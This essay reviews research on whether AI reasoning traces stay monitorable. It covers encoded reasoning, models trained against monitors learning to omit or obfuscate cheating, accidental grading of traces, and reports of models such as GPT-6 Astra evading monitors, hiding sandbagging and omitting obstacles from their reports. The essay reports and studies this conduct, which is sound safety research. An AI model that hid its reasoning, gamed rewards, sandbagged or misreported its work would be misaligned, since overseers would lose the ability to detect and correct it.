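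The researchers regard their results as an upper bound on how well current models can learn to reason in text that readers cannot understand. They told the models exactly what to do, used much simpler tasks than planning an escape, and gave far more guidance than ordinary training would. They also say the bound might be too low, for two reasons. First, their codes may have been unusually hard, and there could be a code that is as easy as the knapsack code and works in any text, though they think this unlikely. Second, they used their strongest methods only on models below the frontier and tested the best models only with prompts. Within each kind of test, the models that succeeded were the more capable ones.

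The second reason seems more serious. A code that works only in arbitrary choices would still be useful to a model that writes software, because programs contain many such choices. The researchers suggest that monitors pay particular attention to details such as variable names.

### Do the odd words in real traces do any work?

The strange vocabulary in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models is the closest thing to encoded reasoning that anyone has seen in ordinary use. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage from o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. They note that odd text can be a harmless by-product of training, which may reinforce a phrase that happened to appear in many successful traces even if it contributed nothing.

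A model could use words like these to reason. Every fine-tuned model in the September 2026 study took 200 steps or fewer to learn to calculate with code words modelled on ones that recur in o3's traces. But the training examples gave each code word a fixed value. The meanings of o3's words seem to shift, which would make them unreliable for storing results. So far, the odd words look more like habit or loose shorthand than a code, but nobody has shown this directly.

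Someone with access to the traces could test whether the odd words matter by deleting them from some traces, deleting the same number of ordinary words from others, and letting the model continue. The second group is needed because any deletion can do harm. When Anthropic trained a model on traces with 5% of the words missing at random, its performance fell slightly, and with 20% missing it fell a lot. If deleting the odd words lowers accuracy no more than deleting ordinary ones, they probably do nothing special. If it lowers accuracy much more, the next step would be to replace each odd word with a plain-English guess at its meaning. If that restores the accuracy, monitors mainly need a glossary; otherwise, researchers would have to look for the meaning in the activations.

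### What would settle it

The same distinction applies to codes in general. Suppose a paraphrase removes more than a fifth of a trace's benefit. If the gap between the two readers closes once the sentinel has more time to think or some examples of the code, the trace still contains reasoning that another model can recover, and the best investment is in better trace tests. If the gap stays above about 0.5 against several strong sentinels, and errors planted in the code carry through to later steps, the model is using the text to reason in a way that no available reader can follow, which would favour investing in interpretability.

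The cheapest way to follow up on the knapsack exception is to continue the two runs that rewarded only the final answer. Each lasted 40 training steps of 64 answers. Extending one run to 400 steps would take at most 26 million tokens, or about $260, assuming generation and training together cost $10 per million. Extending both would show whether the smaller model only needed more training and whether the larger model's answers would become covert.

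Testing whether the exception is confined to knapsack problems would take a larger experiment. A reasonable design would use two models, one of them close to the frontier, and three kinds of cover: knapsack problems, mathematics answers and ordinary programs. Each combination should have three runs, because reinforcement learning results vary. The prompt should leave the model to find its own code, and the reward should depend only on the final answer and on looking innocent. Each run could last 2,000 steps, about 20 times as many as messaging needed, which matches the largest ratio in the fine-tuning results. The 18 runs would generate up to 2.4 billion tokens and cost about $24,000 at the same price, although a frontier model would cost more and probably only its developer could train it this way.

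A run should pass only if accuracy on the hidden task is at least 20 points higher than when the model answers immediately, the monitor's average score is 3 or less, and most of the later values follow a planted error. If only the knapsack runs pass, developers can keep relying on traces and watch the places where a model makes arbitrary choices. If the larger model also passes with ordinary programs, a clean trace from an agent that writes code would be much weaker evidence of safety, and more people should move to interpretability. If every run fails, the worrying result depended on the researchers supplying the encoding, and the harder question is whether training ever encourages a model to invent one ("Does training against a monitor teach models to hide their reasoning?").

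## Does training against a monitor teach models to hide their reasoning?

If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning trace shows it cheating, the model might keep cheating but stop showing it in the trace. Developers could cause this unintentionally, though they are unlikely to teach a commercial model a private code on purpose.

Researchers test this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high reward. They choose a task with a loophole that lets the model score well without doing the work. A monitor reads each trace and lowers the reward when it sees signs of cheating. The researchers also measure cheating independently of the monitor. The penalty has worked if the model cheats less, but it has taught the model to hide its reasoning if the model keeps cheating and the monitor notices less often.

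In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large demonstration that penalising a model's reasoning traces can lead it to hide its cheating. They used coding tasks in which the model could get around the tests.

### Three tasks with loopholes

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran the experiment on small Qwen models. (This is a separate study from the one on loan summaries, whose first author is also called Anwar.) They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks:

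- In Python programming, the model earned its reward by passing two tests that it could see, so code written only for those tests was enough. A third, hidden test caught this.
- On hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number.
- The last task was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The reward depended only on whether the result compiled, even if it meant nothing.

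The researchers made cheating more likely by fine-tuning the Python model on examples of it and putting hints in the mathematics prompt. The monitor was another Qwen model of the same size.

In Python, the penalty reduced cheating for about 400 training steps. The model then went back to cheating, with traces that the monitor accepted. Cheating increased more slowly with the penalty than without it, but the models still learned to cheat and get past the monitor.

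On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy also fell sharply without a penalty. The traces looked like honest work, with correct intermediate steps, but the final answer used the loophole. Anwar and colleagues call this obfuscation, though it needn't be a response to being watched. Giving a negative number takes no reasoning, so the model had nothing to write down, and the intermediate steps may have been a leftover habit. The result may not carry over to tasks that require written reasoning, since Emmons and colleagues (2025) found traces easier to monitor on such tasks.

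The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini rate the final models' traces from 0 to 4 for coverage, which is how fully a trace explains the route to the answer.

| Reward during training | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

In Python and mathematics, training against the monitor produced traces that looked more complete, but the monitor judged them less accurately. Legibility ratings were close to 4 throughout. So general ratings of trace quality can stay high or even improve while the traces become worse evidence of cheating.

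### Leaving steps out or putting them in code

A monitor can miss cheating because the relevant reasoning isn't in the trace, or because it is there in a form the monitor can't read. Anwar and colleagues distinguish these cases using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let I be the mutual information between the trace and whether the model cheated, given the question. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the trace as well as the question. They prove that

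0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2I)

If I is 0.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the ideal monitor gains at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. If training lowers I to 0.0002, no monitor can gain more than 2 points. Omission lowers I in this way. Encoding can leave I high, but a real monitor does much worse than the ideal one because it misreads the text.

To see which of these models would learn, the researchers rewarded a model for misleading the monitor. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, which it couldn't do reliably without a chain of thought. It earned one reward for the right answer and another if the monitor, after reading the chain of thought, predicted a wrong answer.

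When trained only to solve the equations, the model got nearly all of them right and wrote about 150 tokens per trace. With the second reward, the monitor still rejected almost every trace, but the traces shrank to about 100 tokens and accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points, to just under 60%. The model was leaving steps out and doing them in its activations, where it often got them wrong.

The researchers then added a reward for traces that make the model's own answer more predictable, which discourages leaving out steps. In one of five runs, the model stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three others, it still left out some steps and sometimes wrote errors in the trace that it ignored in the answer. In the fifth, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't follow and failed to solve the equations.

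In that fifth run, the researchers had also told the monitor not to reject a trace just because it seemed incomplete. Leaving steps out no longer misled the monitor, and the model turned to encoding. The new instructions had the opposite effect on the larger, 7-billion-parameter model when it was trained with the predictability reward. It more or less stopped misleading the monitor, which had still wrongly rejected 80% of its traces under the original instructions. Without that reward, the new instructions only delayed the problem, and the larger model eventually misled the monitor 90% of the time.

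One run of a small model is weak evidence that blocking omission leads to encoding. The researchers excluded runs that ignored the required format, and their prompt suggested using several languages, which the monitor could read, hoping to elicit a code. There is stronger evidence that omission is easier than encoding for these models, and it is consistent with other models' difficulty with steganographic reasoning.

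### Why the remedies differ

A model that omits reasoning from its trace has to do that reasoning silently, so its no-CoT ability limits what it can hide. The small Qwen model gave more wrong answers as a result. A model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can do much more reasoning without writing it down, might lose little or no accuracy. Developers can respond by removing the training pressure on traces, rewarding models for explaining their answers, or looking for the missing steps in the activations.

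Encoding has no such limit, but the reasoning remains in the trace, where paraphrasing or a second reader might detect it. Anwar and colleagues also suggest using the model as its own monitor, since it can presumably read its own encoding. They cite Stickland and Korbak (2025), who found that this worked best for a model trained to write steganographic traces. Self-monitoring would be less useful with a model that doesn't honestly report what it reads.

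Training that discourages models from omitting their reasoning can make them more likely to encode it. On the three tasks with loopholes, models trained with the predictability reward stopped cheating in Python, never started in mathematics, and cheated much less in Lean, even with the monitor penalty in place. Coverage rose to 2.6, 3.3 and 2.5. But the reward depends on how well the model itself can predict its answer from its trace, so it rewards a private code just as it rewards plain English. Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring predictability with a different model, though they expect this to be harder.

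The predictability reward's effect on accuracy is also unclear. After training on difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 81.6% with the predictability reward and 91.4% with the ordinary one. But it scored 91.3% with the predictability reward when the prompt included an explanation that graders favoured predictable answers. With that prompt, it also repeated its answer at least twice in 55% of its traces, compared with 4% with the standard prompt.

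### Pressure on the answer alone

A developer can decide not to grade traces, but it has to grade answers, and Korbak and colleagues worried that this could change the traces too. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tests for this "feedback spillover". In one task, a model works out whether a new object will set off a detector, then answers with a short explanation. The researchers penalise the word "detector" only in the answer and check whether it also becomes rarer in the trace. In another task, the model has a terminal and can cheat by reading a script that contains the correct answer.

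Spillover can happen, as the title suggests, but banning a word is a crude kind of pressure, and a trace can still show the reasoning without that word. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier work as inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning in general harms monitorability at all. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists indirect pressure as one reason to expect monitorability to decline.

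Ryan Greenblatt guesses that spillover already matters in commercial models. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, he estimates that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because of how Anthropic trains them. Claude doesn't clearly separate its thinking from its answer and sometimes thinks in the answer, so training that grades the answer also grades some of the thinking. He expects this to affect how much reasoning Claude tends to write out more than how much it needs to write out to solve a task. If he's right, reasoning traces would become less informative on easy tasks long before hard ones.

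### When developers graded traces by accident

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they try not to train on traces. In 2026, both disclosed that they had done so by mistake.

| Model | Share of training episodes in which the trace was visible to the grader |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% (earlier estimate: about 8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
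| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These accidents are natural experiments at full scale, on the models that matter most. But they are badly controlled, because the models differ in much more than their exposure. We can't conclude from the table alone that Mythos 5 should hide ten times as much of its reasoning as Opus 4.8.

OpenAI found its mistake after building a system that automatically detects when traces are graded. It then checked for effects on the models. Letting the graders see the trace had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found that the score was unaffected. This was the closest thing to a controlled experiment in any of these incidents, but OpenAI did not make the same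 comparison for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI showed a draft to outside researchers, and their assessment is in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed that the accident had probably done little harm, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The reviewer still saw a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught the models not to mention misaligned goals or other alarming things.

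The remaining concern is that a model could learn to hide something it rarely mentions. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader penalises it only then. The grader's average behaviour would hardly change and the monitorability score might not move, yet the model could learn to stop mentioning that desire. The review gives the share of all training affected in this scenario as 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. Even that could be a lot of training, because if the full run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research supposes, the grader would have penalised traces totalling about 150 million tokens.

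OpenAI also pointed to experiments in which different amounts of pressure did not change various properties of traces. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models did. The reviewer found this convincing for the properties tested, but noted that those properties didn't include rare admissions of bad intentions, which training might suppress at a different speed. OpenAI's staff thought the 0.1% scenario unlikely but could not say why publicly. The reviewer thought the case would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence.

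A model that has stopped mentioning its goals might still write out its plan when it tries to do harm. Researchers would lose evidence about whether the model is aligned, but a monitor might still catch the harmful action.

In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8% of episodes, all of them in office work, graphical computer use or a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic didn't know how much this had changed the model's reasoning, but thought it could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Replacing the traces with paraphrases did not lower the model's mathematics scores, which is some evidence that it doesn't encode hidden reasoning in the wording of its traces when doing mathematics. This test can't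 detect reasoning that the model leaves out of its traces, because paraphrasing changes only what is written there.

Anthropic's August report revised the estimates and added more models. The company said it had previously believed that almost all the leaks were closed, but then found more. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company now thinks the exposure made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. The evidence is from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed. Anthropic saw no sign that the traces had become more unfaithful. The two reports fit omission better than encoding, but Anthropic has not published a version of Mythos Preview trained without the error, so other changes in the model could explain the result.

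These accidents look easy to prevent. Redwood Research estimates that it would have taken a few hours to notice the error in the earlier Claude models, and a couple of weeks to build a reasonably reliable process for catching such errors. Someone could read 100 random examples of what the grader sees. If the trace is visible in 8% of all examples, the chance of finding at least one visible trace is above 99.9%. The chance falls to 78% if the rate is 1.5%, and to 24% if it is 0.27%, so rarer leaks need an automated test, such as changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes.

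The same article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI's disclosure came later, which shows how little outsiders can tell about a model's training from its traces.

### An experiment with realistic pressure

The accidents raise the question of how much training against an ordinary grader changes a reasoning trace that the grader only sometimes sees. Demonstrations of heavy pressure don't answer this question.

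A small experiment could train one mid-sized open-weight reasoning model on programming tasks with a loophole. The loophole should be hard enough to find that the model rarely manages to cheat when it has to answer immediately. Otherwise, as with the negative numbers, there would be no reasoning to hide. The model would be trained in four different ways, and the grader would mark down any shortcut it noticed.

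| What the grader sees | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing (tests alone decide the reward) | The baseline |
| The answer | Indirect pressure |
| The answer, and the trace in 8% of episodes | An accident like Anthropic's |
| The answer and the trace every time | Deliberate grading of traces |

Each form needs three runs. With 500 training steps of 64 answers and 2,000 tokens per answer, each run would use 64 million tokens. At the $10 per million assumed earlier, all 12 runs would cost about $7,700, plus the cost of the grader. The 8% version would expose only about 2,600 traces to the grader, far fewer than an accident at a frontier company would. The researchers should therefore measure detection throughout training to see how quickly it falls as the number of graded traces grows.

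A monitor that played no part in training should judge at least 300 cheating attempts from each run. A drop in its detection rate of at least 10 percentage points from the baseline in all three runs would count as hiding. Having both the trained model and another model predict the answer from the trace would help distinguish omission from encoding. If both get worse at this, the trained model is leaving information out. If only the other model gets worse, the trace probably contains a code. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's monitorability tests and the code for its score, so researchers running this experiment could also check whether that score falls when detection does.

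The researchers could cover the rare events in the review of OpenAI's accident by first fine-tuning the model to mention a harmless but unwelcome preference in 1% of its traces and to act on it occasionally. If training removes the mentions but not the behaviour, an unchanged monitorability score is much less reassuring.

If models omit reasoning from their traces only when the grader always sees the trace, that would be a reason to keep graders from seeing traces, but not to move many people to interpretability. Omission when the grader sees the trace 8% of the time would be more serious, because researchers would have to discount the traces of models whose graders had seen traces by accident, and perhaps of later models trained on those models' output. More researchers should then work on reading activations. The case for interpretability is strongest if grading the answer alone causes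 omission, because every developer has to grade answers.

If the model encodes its reasoning in any version of the experiment, the researchers should run more paraphrase and two-reader tests, and use interpretability if no other reader can recover the reasoning. If traces stay informative even under constant grading, the researchers should repeat that version with a grader told to look for cheating in the trace. If the model still hides nothing, that would be a good reason to keep most of the effort on trace monitoring, at least for models of that size.

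## Are the traces of newer models becoming less informative?

Experiments that train a model against a monitor show how traces could become less informative. Researchers can check whether they have by running the same tests on each new model after training. OpenAI now reports two such measurements. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its trace, and CoT controllability is how often a model obeys an instruction about its trace. Trace monitoring gets harder if monitorability falls, and probably also if controllability rises, because a model that can shape its trace may be able to keep things out of it.

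### How to score a monitor

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) treats monitorability as a property of both the model and the monitor. For example, a monitor that can't read French will fail on a French trace even if the trace contains all the relevant information.

To score a monitor, researchers have to know what the model did without relying on the trace. The study uses three kinds of test:

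- Intervention tests add something to the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, researchers tell a model that nobody will deploy it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If it then gets more questions wrong, the monitor should find signs of the warning's influence in the trace.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. If the model gets the answer right, the monitor should find evidence that it used one of them.
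- Outcome tests use behaviour that the result gives away. If a model passes all the tests on an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

The researchers then multiply two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

In an outcome test, the true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and is honest in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin for each run would score 0.25, and flagging every run would score 0.

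The g-mean² doesn't depend on how often the model cheats, which matters because newer models may cheat less. A more common measure, F1, does depend on it. F1 combines the share of cheating runs that the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest ones. Its g-mean² is 0.98 however often the model cheats. Its F1 is 0.99 if the model cheats half the time, but only 0.66 if the model cheats 1% of the time, because half the alarms are then false. By F1, a model that cheats less would look harder to monitor even if its traces were just as informative.

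### Longer traces and larger models

The results in 2025 were mostly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that monitors did better when the traces were longer. A monitor given only the trace did much better than one given only the model's actions and answers. There were exceptions. For example, monitorability was very low on a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user.

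OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. OpenAI warned that two runs can't rule out a decline at larger scales.

To study model size, the researchers trained a family of models, the largest with up to about a hundred times as much computing power as the smallest in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then gave each model the same reinforcement learning. A small model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chose the small model would need extra computing and accept a small loss of ability, which together are called the monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain, because the researchers trained only one model of each size and the medium-sized one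 didn't fit the trend.

Follow-up questions may also recover some of the information that short traces leave out. When the researchers asked a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and showed the monitor the new trace, monitorability improved. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, because the new traces revealed more than the replies did.

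### Obeying instructions about the trace

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the 13 models in the study followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces.

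The models were much better at following such instructions in their answers than in their traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 61.9% of the time in its answers and 2.7% of the time in its traces, according to the technology site GReverse. Telling models about monitoring raised their control over their traces by at most 4 percentage points. Stronger models also tended to mention the instruction in their traces even when told not to, and The Decoder notes that a monitor could easily detect this.

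Six months later, OpenAI measured much higher scores for newer models. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction. In its own test, the UK's AISI measured 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. The two sets of figures differ too much to treat either as an absolute level, but both show a large rise.

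OpenAI compared traces of similar length because a longer trace gives a model more chances to break the instruction. A model with a 98% chance of following the instruction in each sentence will follow it throughout a 20-sentence trace 67% of the time, but throughout a 50-sentence trace only 36% of the time.

The same arithmetic makes the jump look less sudden. Suppose that a trace of about 1,000 tokens has 50 sentences, that one slip counts as a failure, and that slips are independent. To get OpenAI's scores, GPT-5.5 would have to slip in about 8% of sentences, Sol in 4% and Astra in 1%. Real slips are probably not independent, since GPT-5.5 often reasoned about whether to follow the instruction. But a steady fall in the slip rate could still produce an apparent jump in the score.

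Some of the rise could come from silent reasoning. When OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else, its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still got the answer right. If a model doesn't need its trace to reach the answer, it can write anything there. But silent reasoning can't explain all of the rise, because Astra can also control its trace while writing out real working in it. When told to alternate capital and small letters, it did so throughout a physics calculation in its trace. GPT-5.5 and Sol also got the answer right, but neither followed the instruction.

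### Astra under ordinary conditions

A model that can control its trace need not do so, so OpenAI also ran its monitorability tests on Astra without asking it to hide anything. Sol was the monitor. These are the overall results:

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap when traces were long |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
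| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty traces more often than Sol. With both models at medium reasoning effort, Astra's traces were much shorter, and it scored lower on almost every test. When the models were compared using longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests, which involved secret side tasks, impossible coding problems and health questions with missing evidence.

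Each point in this comparison is one setting for reasoning effort, so at equal trace length OpenAI is usually comparing Astra at a high setting with Sol at a lower one. This shows that a developer can recover much of the lost monitorability by having the model reason for longer, but it doesn't explain why Astra writes less than Sol at the same setting.

On two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its traces were as long as Sol's. In one, the prompt for a health question included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace seemed unrelated to that opinion. On the impossible coding problems, when both models' traces were short, Astra tended to describe its cheating as ordinary programming, while Sol wrote more openly that it was getting around a restriction. Astra's wording makes monitoring harder, though OpenAI does not consider it good evidence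 of deliberate concealment.

The higher score for actions is only partly reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often only because Astra hid them less well. Some differences may also be noise, because OpenAI reports an outcome test even if the model showed the behaviour only three times. Missing one case can then lower the score by a third.

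Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If, to use invented numbers, monitors caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by a third rather than by half.

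### Astra when it has something to hide

OpenAI also told Astra to misbehave and to keep a monitor from noticing. In one set of tests, Astra did a real programming job while secretly sabotaging a copy of OpenAI's systems. It was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the trace, especially when it had step-by-step instructions and reasoned briefly. A monitor designed for the test that could see everything caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's production system did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

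In a second test, which required escaping a restricted environment, no attempt got past a monitor that saw everything. When Astra reasoned for longer, it was more likely to mention what it was doing, which made it easier to catch from its trace.

Mentioning a monitor in the prompt was sometimes enough to change Astra's traces. Astra rarely attacked a planted target on its own, so OpenAI instructed it to. When the prompt didn't mention a monitor, a monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. When the prompt did mention one, the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, and Astra wrote much less. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning effort had no trace at all. This is worrying because the prompt didn't ask Astra to evade the monitor, though it did say that the monitor could read Astra's reasoning but not its actions, which may have worked as a hint. A monitor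 that saw the actions still caught every attack.

Astra did best at hiding sandbagging. When OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, they lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that searched the traces for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

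Showing the monitor the actions didn't help it catch much sandbagging. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring, run on the full record, caught almost no sandbagging by either model on the knowledge test. On the programming tasks, it caught 2.1% of Astra's sandbagging when Astra was trying to avoid detection. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Traces are most valuable for detecting sandbagging because actions reveal so little about it, but Astra's traces are least dependable for this purpose.

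Tests of monitorability depend on the same traces. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable, the monitor caught less of its cheating than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. A model might therefore be able to distort its score by making itself seem easier or harder to monitor. But telling Astra to be more monitorable didn't raise its score above the ordinary level, which is odd because Astra otherwise follows instructions about its trace so well.

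Astra had much less success when it needed the trace. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them during a programming job. Astra solved some, but a monitor that saw everything always detected the hidden work. This fits the finding that models struggle with steganographic reasoning. But the monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming job. The reasoning behind a harmful plan might look more like ordinary work.

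### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. In system card passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Monitors that saw both the trace and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, but the new one was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

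The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes the other results harder to trust, because a model that recognises a test may write a different trace than it would in ordinary use. The blogger thinks trace monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will. The published results don't support so broad a claim, since monitors that also see actions still detect sabotage, but it may be about right for sandbagging.

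The model may also be writing less. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test of long professional assignments, with 22% fewer output tokens. That count covers the whole output, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the trace. But customers pay by the token, which gives developers a steady incentive to shorten traces.

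### What changed between GPT-5 and Astra

A week before that launch, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study of what had made its models' traces harder to monitor. The study measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models had written affected no-CoT ability and CoT controllability, which it used as stand-ins for monitorability.

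Better pretraining improved no-CoT ability. The researchers measured pretraining quality by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress may reduce monitorability somewhat without anyone choosing it.

Some architectural changes also improved no-CoT ability (see "Will developers build models that need less written reasoning?"). Tomek Korbak, one of the study's authors, had said in September that he and his colleagues attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to its architecture. The study's results are consistent with that explanation, because a change can have an effect in an experiment but too small an effect in Astra to matter.

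Reinforcement learning and text from other models could increase controllability. This is surprising because OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning on mathematics cut a small open-weight model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. The study also found that models had less control over their traces when they reasoned for longer, and that larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect levelled off. Perhaps the mathematics training made traces longer and therefore harder to control, while the varied training of a commercial model teaches it to follow instructions everywhere, including in its trace. If so, the low scores in March were not a lasting feature of reasoning models.

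Pachocki and colleagues conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces, but call both measurements imperfect. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their traces were no more successful at evading monitoring. This may be because obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is a different skill from recognising which thoughts would be incriminating and working without them. A rise in controllability alone should therefore worry us less than a fall in a monitor's detection rate, and Astra's results are worrying mainly because they show both.

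### Figures from other developers and AISI

AISI also found that people could generally understand Astra's raw traces, but Astra wrote in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and used more unclear phrases. AISI expects that some of these phrases would make sense with more context. It has preliminary evidence that Astra's traces become less legible later in a long task, when an agent is most likely to have the access needed to do harm. AISI did not test whether Astra can evade monitors.

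OpenAI normally gives outside monitors summaries instead of raw traces, so they usually can't use those traces, however informative they are. In AISI's tests of long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Comparing OpenAI with other companies is difficult. Later Claude models have gained some control over their traces, but less abruptly than Astra did, and Anthropic accidentally graded traces, which makes it hard to say what caused the change. The main comparisons leave out Google's Gemini models, which were not among the 13 models in the March study or the three outside models that OpenAI named in its 2025 comparison. OpenAI chose those three because it could read their full traces. The sharp recent decline has therefore been found only in OpenAI's models, and it may or may not hold for the rest of the industry.

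### Silent reasoning, short traces or better control?

The decline under ordinary conditions seems to come mostly from shorter traces, since much of it disappears when Astra writes more. Latent reasoning is probably one reason Astra needs to write less. It can solve far harder problems than Sol without any trace, and OpenAI says Astra seems to have less need to put its reasoning into words. Better instruction-following can't explain this part of the decline, because the ordinary tests didn't ask Astra to hide anything. But it probably explains much of the rise in controllability and much of Astra's success at hiding sandbagging when told to.

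To separate these explanations, researchers should compare the old and new models on tasks that both still need a trace to solve. They would first run both models with reasoning switched off to find which tasks each can do without written reasoning. They would then run both with reasoning on, using three prompts: an ordinary one, a request to state every consideration that affects the decision, and one that mentions a monitor. The same monitor would read all the traces.

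| When the monitor does worse on the newer model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only on tasks that the newer model can do silently and the older one can't | Latent reasoning has replaced written reasoning |
| Also on tasks for which both need a trace, but not when the prompt asks for every consideration | The newer model writes less out of habit |
| Only when the prompt mentions a monitor | The newer model is using its control over the trace |

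The second row is the least certain, because a model that needs a trace for the whole task may still do more of the steps without writing them down. If the monitor keeps doing worse even when the prompt asks for more detail, latent reasoning becomes a more likely explanation. The researchers should also give each model the same formatting instructions for its answer and its trace, and score control of the trace only on questions the model gets wrong without a trace. If control of those traces rises sharply while control of answers barely improves, the change is specific to traces rather than a general improvement in following instructions.

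With 300 cases of misbehaviour in each group, the researchers could detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the monitor's success rate. Testing two models on two groups of tasks with three prompts would require 3,600 cases. If the models misbehave in one run out of ten and write 2,000 tokens per run, the runs would total 72 million tokens and cost about $2,200 at an assumed $30 per million. The monitor and an equal number of honest runs for it to read would add to the cost. OpenAI would have to run the test on Astra or give AISI the necessary access, because ordinary customers can't switch off its reasoning or read its raw traces. Anyone could run the test on successive versions of an open-weight model.

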